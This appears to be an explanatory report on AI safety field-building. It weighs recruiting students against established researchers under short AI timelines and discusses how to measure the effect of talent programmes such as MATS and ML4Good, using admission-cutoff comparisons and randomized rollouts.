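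*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* argues that field-building has a deadline, because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work. It recommends prioritizing graduate students with relevant skills and professors in related fields.

The value of outreach depends heavily on when AI takes over. Suppose outreach reaches an undergraduate and an established researcher in January 2027. The student needs three years of training, and the researcher needs six months to change subject. Each then does equally useful work until AI takes over.

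| AI takes over research in January | Student's useful years | Researcher's useful years | Students needed to match one researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2033 | 3 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 2037 | 7 | 9.5 | 1.4 |

Students may be easier to persuade than established researchers. If the same effort could persuade either three students or one researcher, the researcher would be the slightly better choice with a 2031 deadline, and the students would be clearly better with a 2037 deadline. This comparison favors students because it assumes their work would be as useful as the researcher's. An established researcher may also bring a laboratory and several doctoral students.

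The three-year figure is a rough guess based on a University of Chicago organiser's estimate that very junior people take at least that long to reach a good research organisation. But one contributor to the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's essay reported often seeing people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Those students probably had strong technical skills already.

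Automation strengthens the case for experienced people. The employers MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out experiments. Senior engineers got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed bad designs that juniors often accepted. The skills that employers expected to keep their value, such as choosing a good research question, also take the longest to learn.

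Some programmes have adjusted. For its spring 2026 camps in South Africa, Canada and Europe, ML4Good was especially interested in professionals who could contribute soon. That priority seems sensible in Bangalore, where many engineers already have the technical skills. In a city with few such engineers, organisers may have to choose between waiting for students to qualify and concentrating on officials, whose decisions could matter before 2030. If advanced AI took another 15 years, stopping student outreach everywhere would be a mistake, because the field would lack the senior people it needs.

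### How to measure what a programme changed

Thomas-Walters examined 17 talent programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the surveys behind their results. As a remedy, Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above an admission cutoff with those just below it.

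The method works because scores are imprecise. One senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that their ratings had typically changed by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest was initially rated below average. Two applicants whose scores differ by half a point may therefore be equally good, even when only one gets in.

Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70. After eighteen months, 60% of those who scored 70 to 74 work full-time on AI safety, compared with 45% of those who scored 65 to 69. Some of that gap reflects ability. If each extra point goes with a one-point rise in the percentage working in the field, and the groups' average scores differ by five, then

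effect = (60 − 45) − (1 × 5) = 10 percentage points

Researchers could find most of the outcomes in public profiles and publications, but they would need a lawful basis to use old application scores. They should also define success before looking at the results.

The main difficulty is sample size. Even a simple comparison would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, or about 95 in each group for a rise to 70%. Most programmes are too small for this and would have to pool their data.

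Comparing people on either side of a score cut-off also requires that the cut-off determine who gets a place. MATS used scores only to decide which applicants could approach mentors, who then ranked those applicants. For MATS, it would be more informative to compare the last people to get offers with those highest on the waiting lists.

Ryan Kidd objected that MATS aims to get people into the field faster, and that assigning places at random would waste the time of volunteer mentors who want the strongest fellows. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants wouldn't change any admissions and could measure how quickly people found their first role.

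Someone with experience at ML4Good said that the best three participants in a camp may do more than the other twelve combined, and that comparing applicants near the admission cutoff can't measure a camp's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters, answering another reader's question about the most impressive applicants in general, argued that they are also the most likely to have found a role without a fellowship. Both points could be right, and only a lottery that included top applicants would show how much a programme helps them.

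None of these comparisons measures the effect of outreach, because everyone who applies has already heard of the field. A funder planning groups at 40 universities could choose 20 at random to start immediately and open the others two years later. Researchers would then count how many people at each university began a supervised alignment project or found a research job.

They would also have to ask employers whom they would have hired otherwise. If the number of jobs is fixed, students from the first 20 universities might take posts that equally good candidates from elsewhere would have filled. The trial would then look like a success even though the field had not grown.
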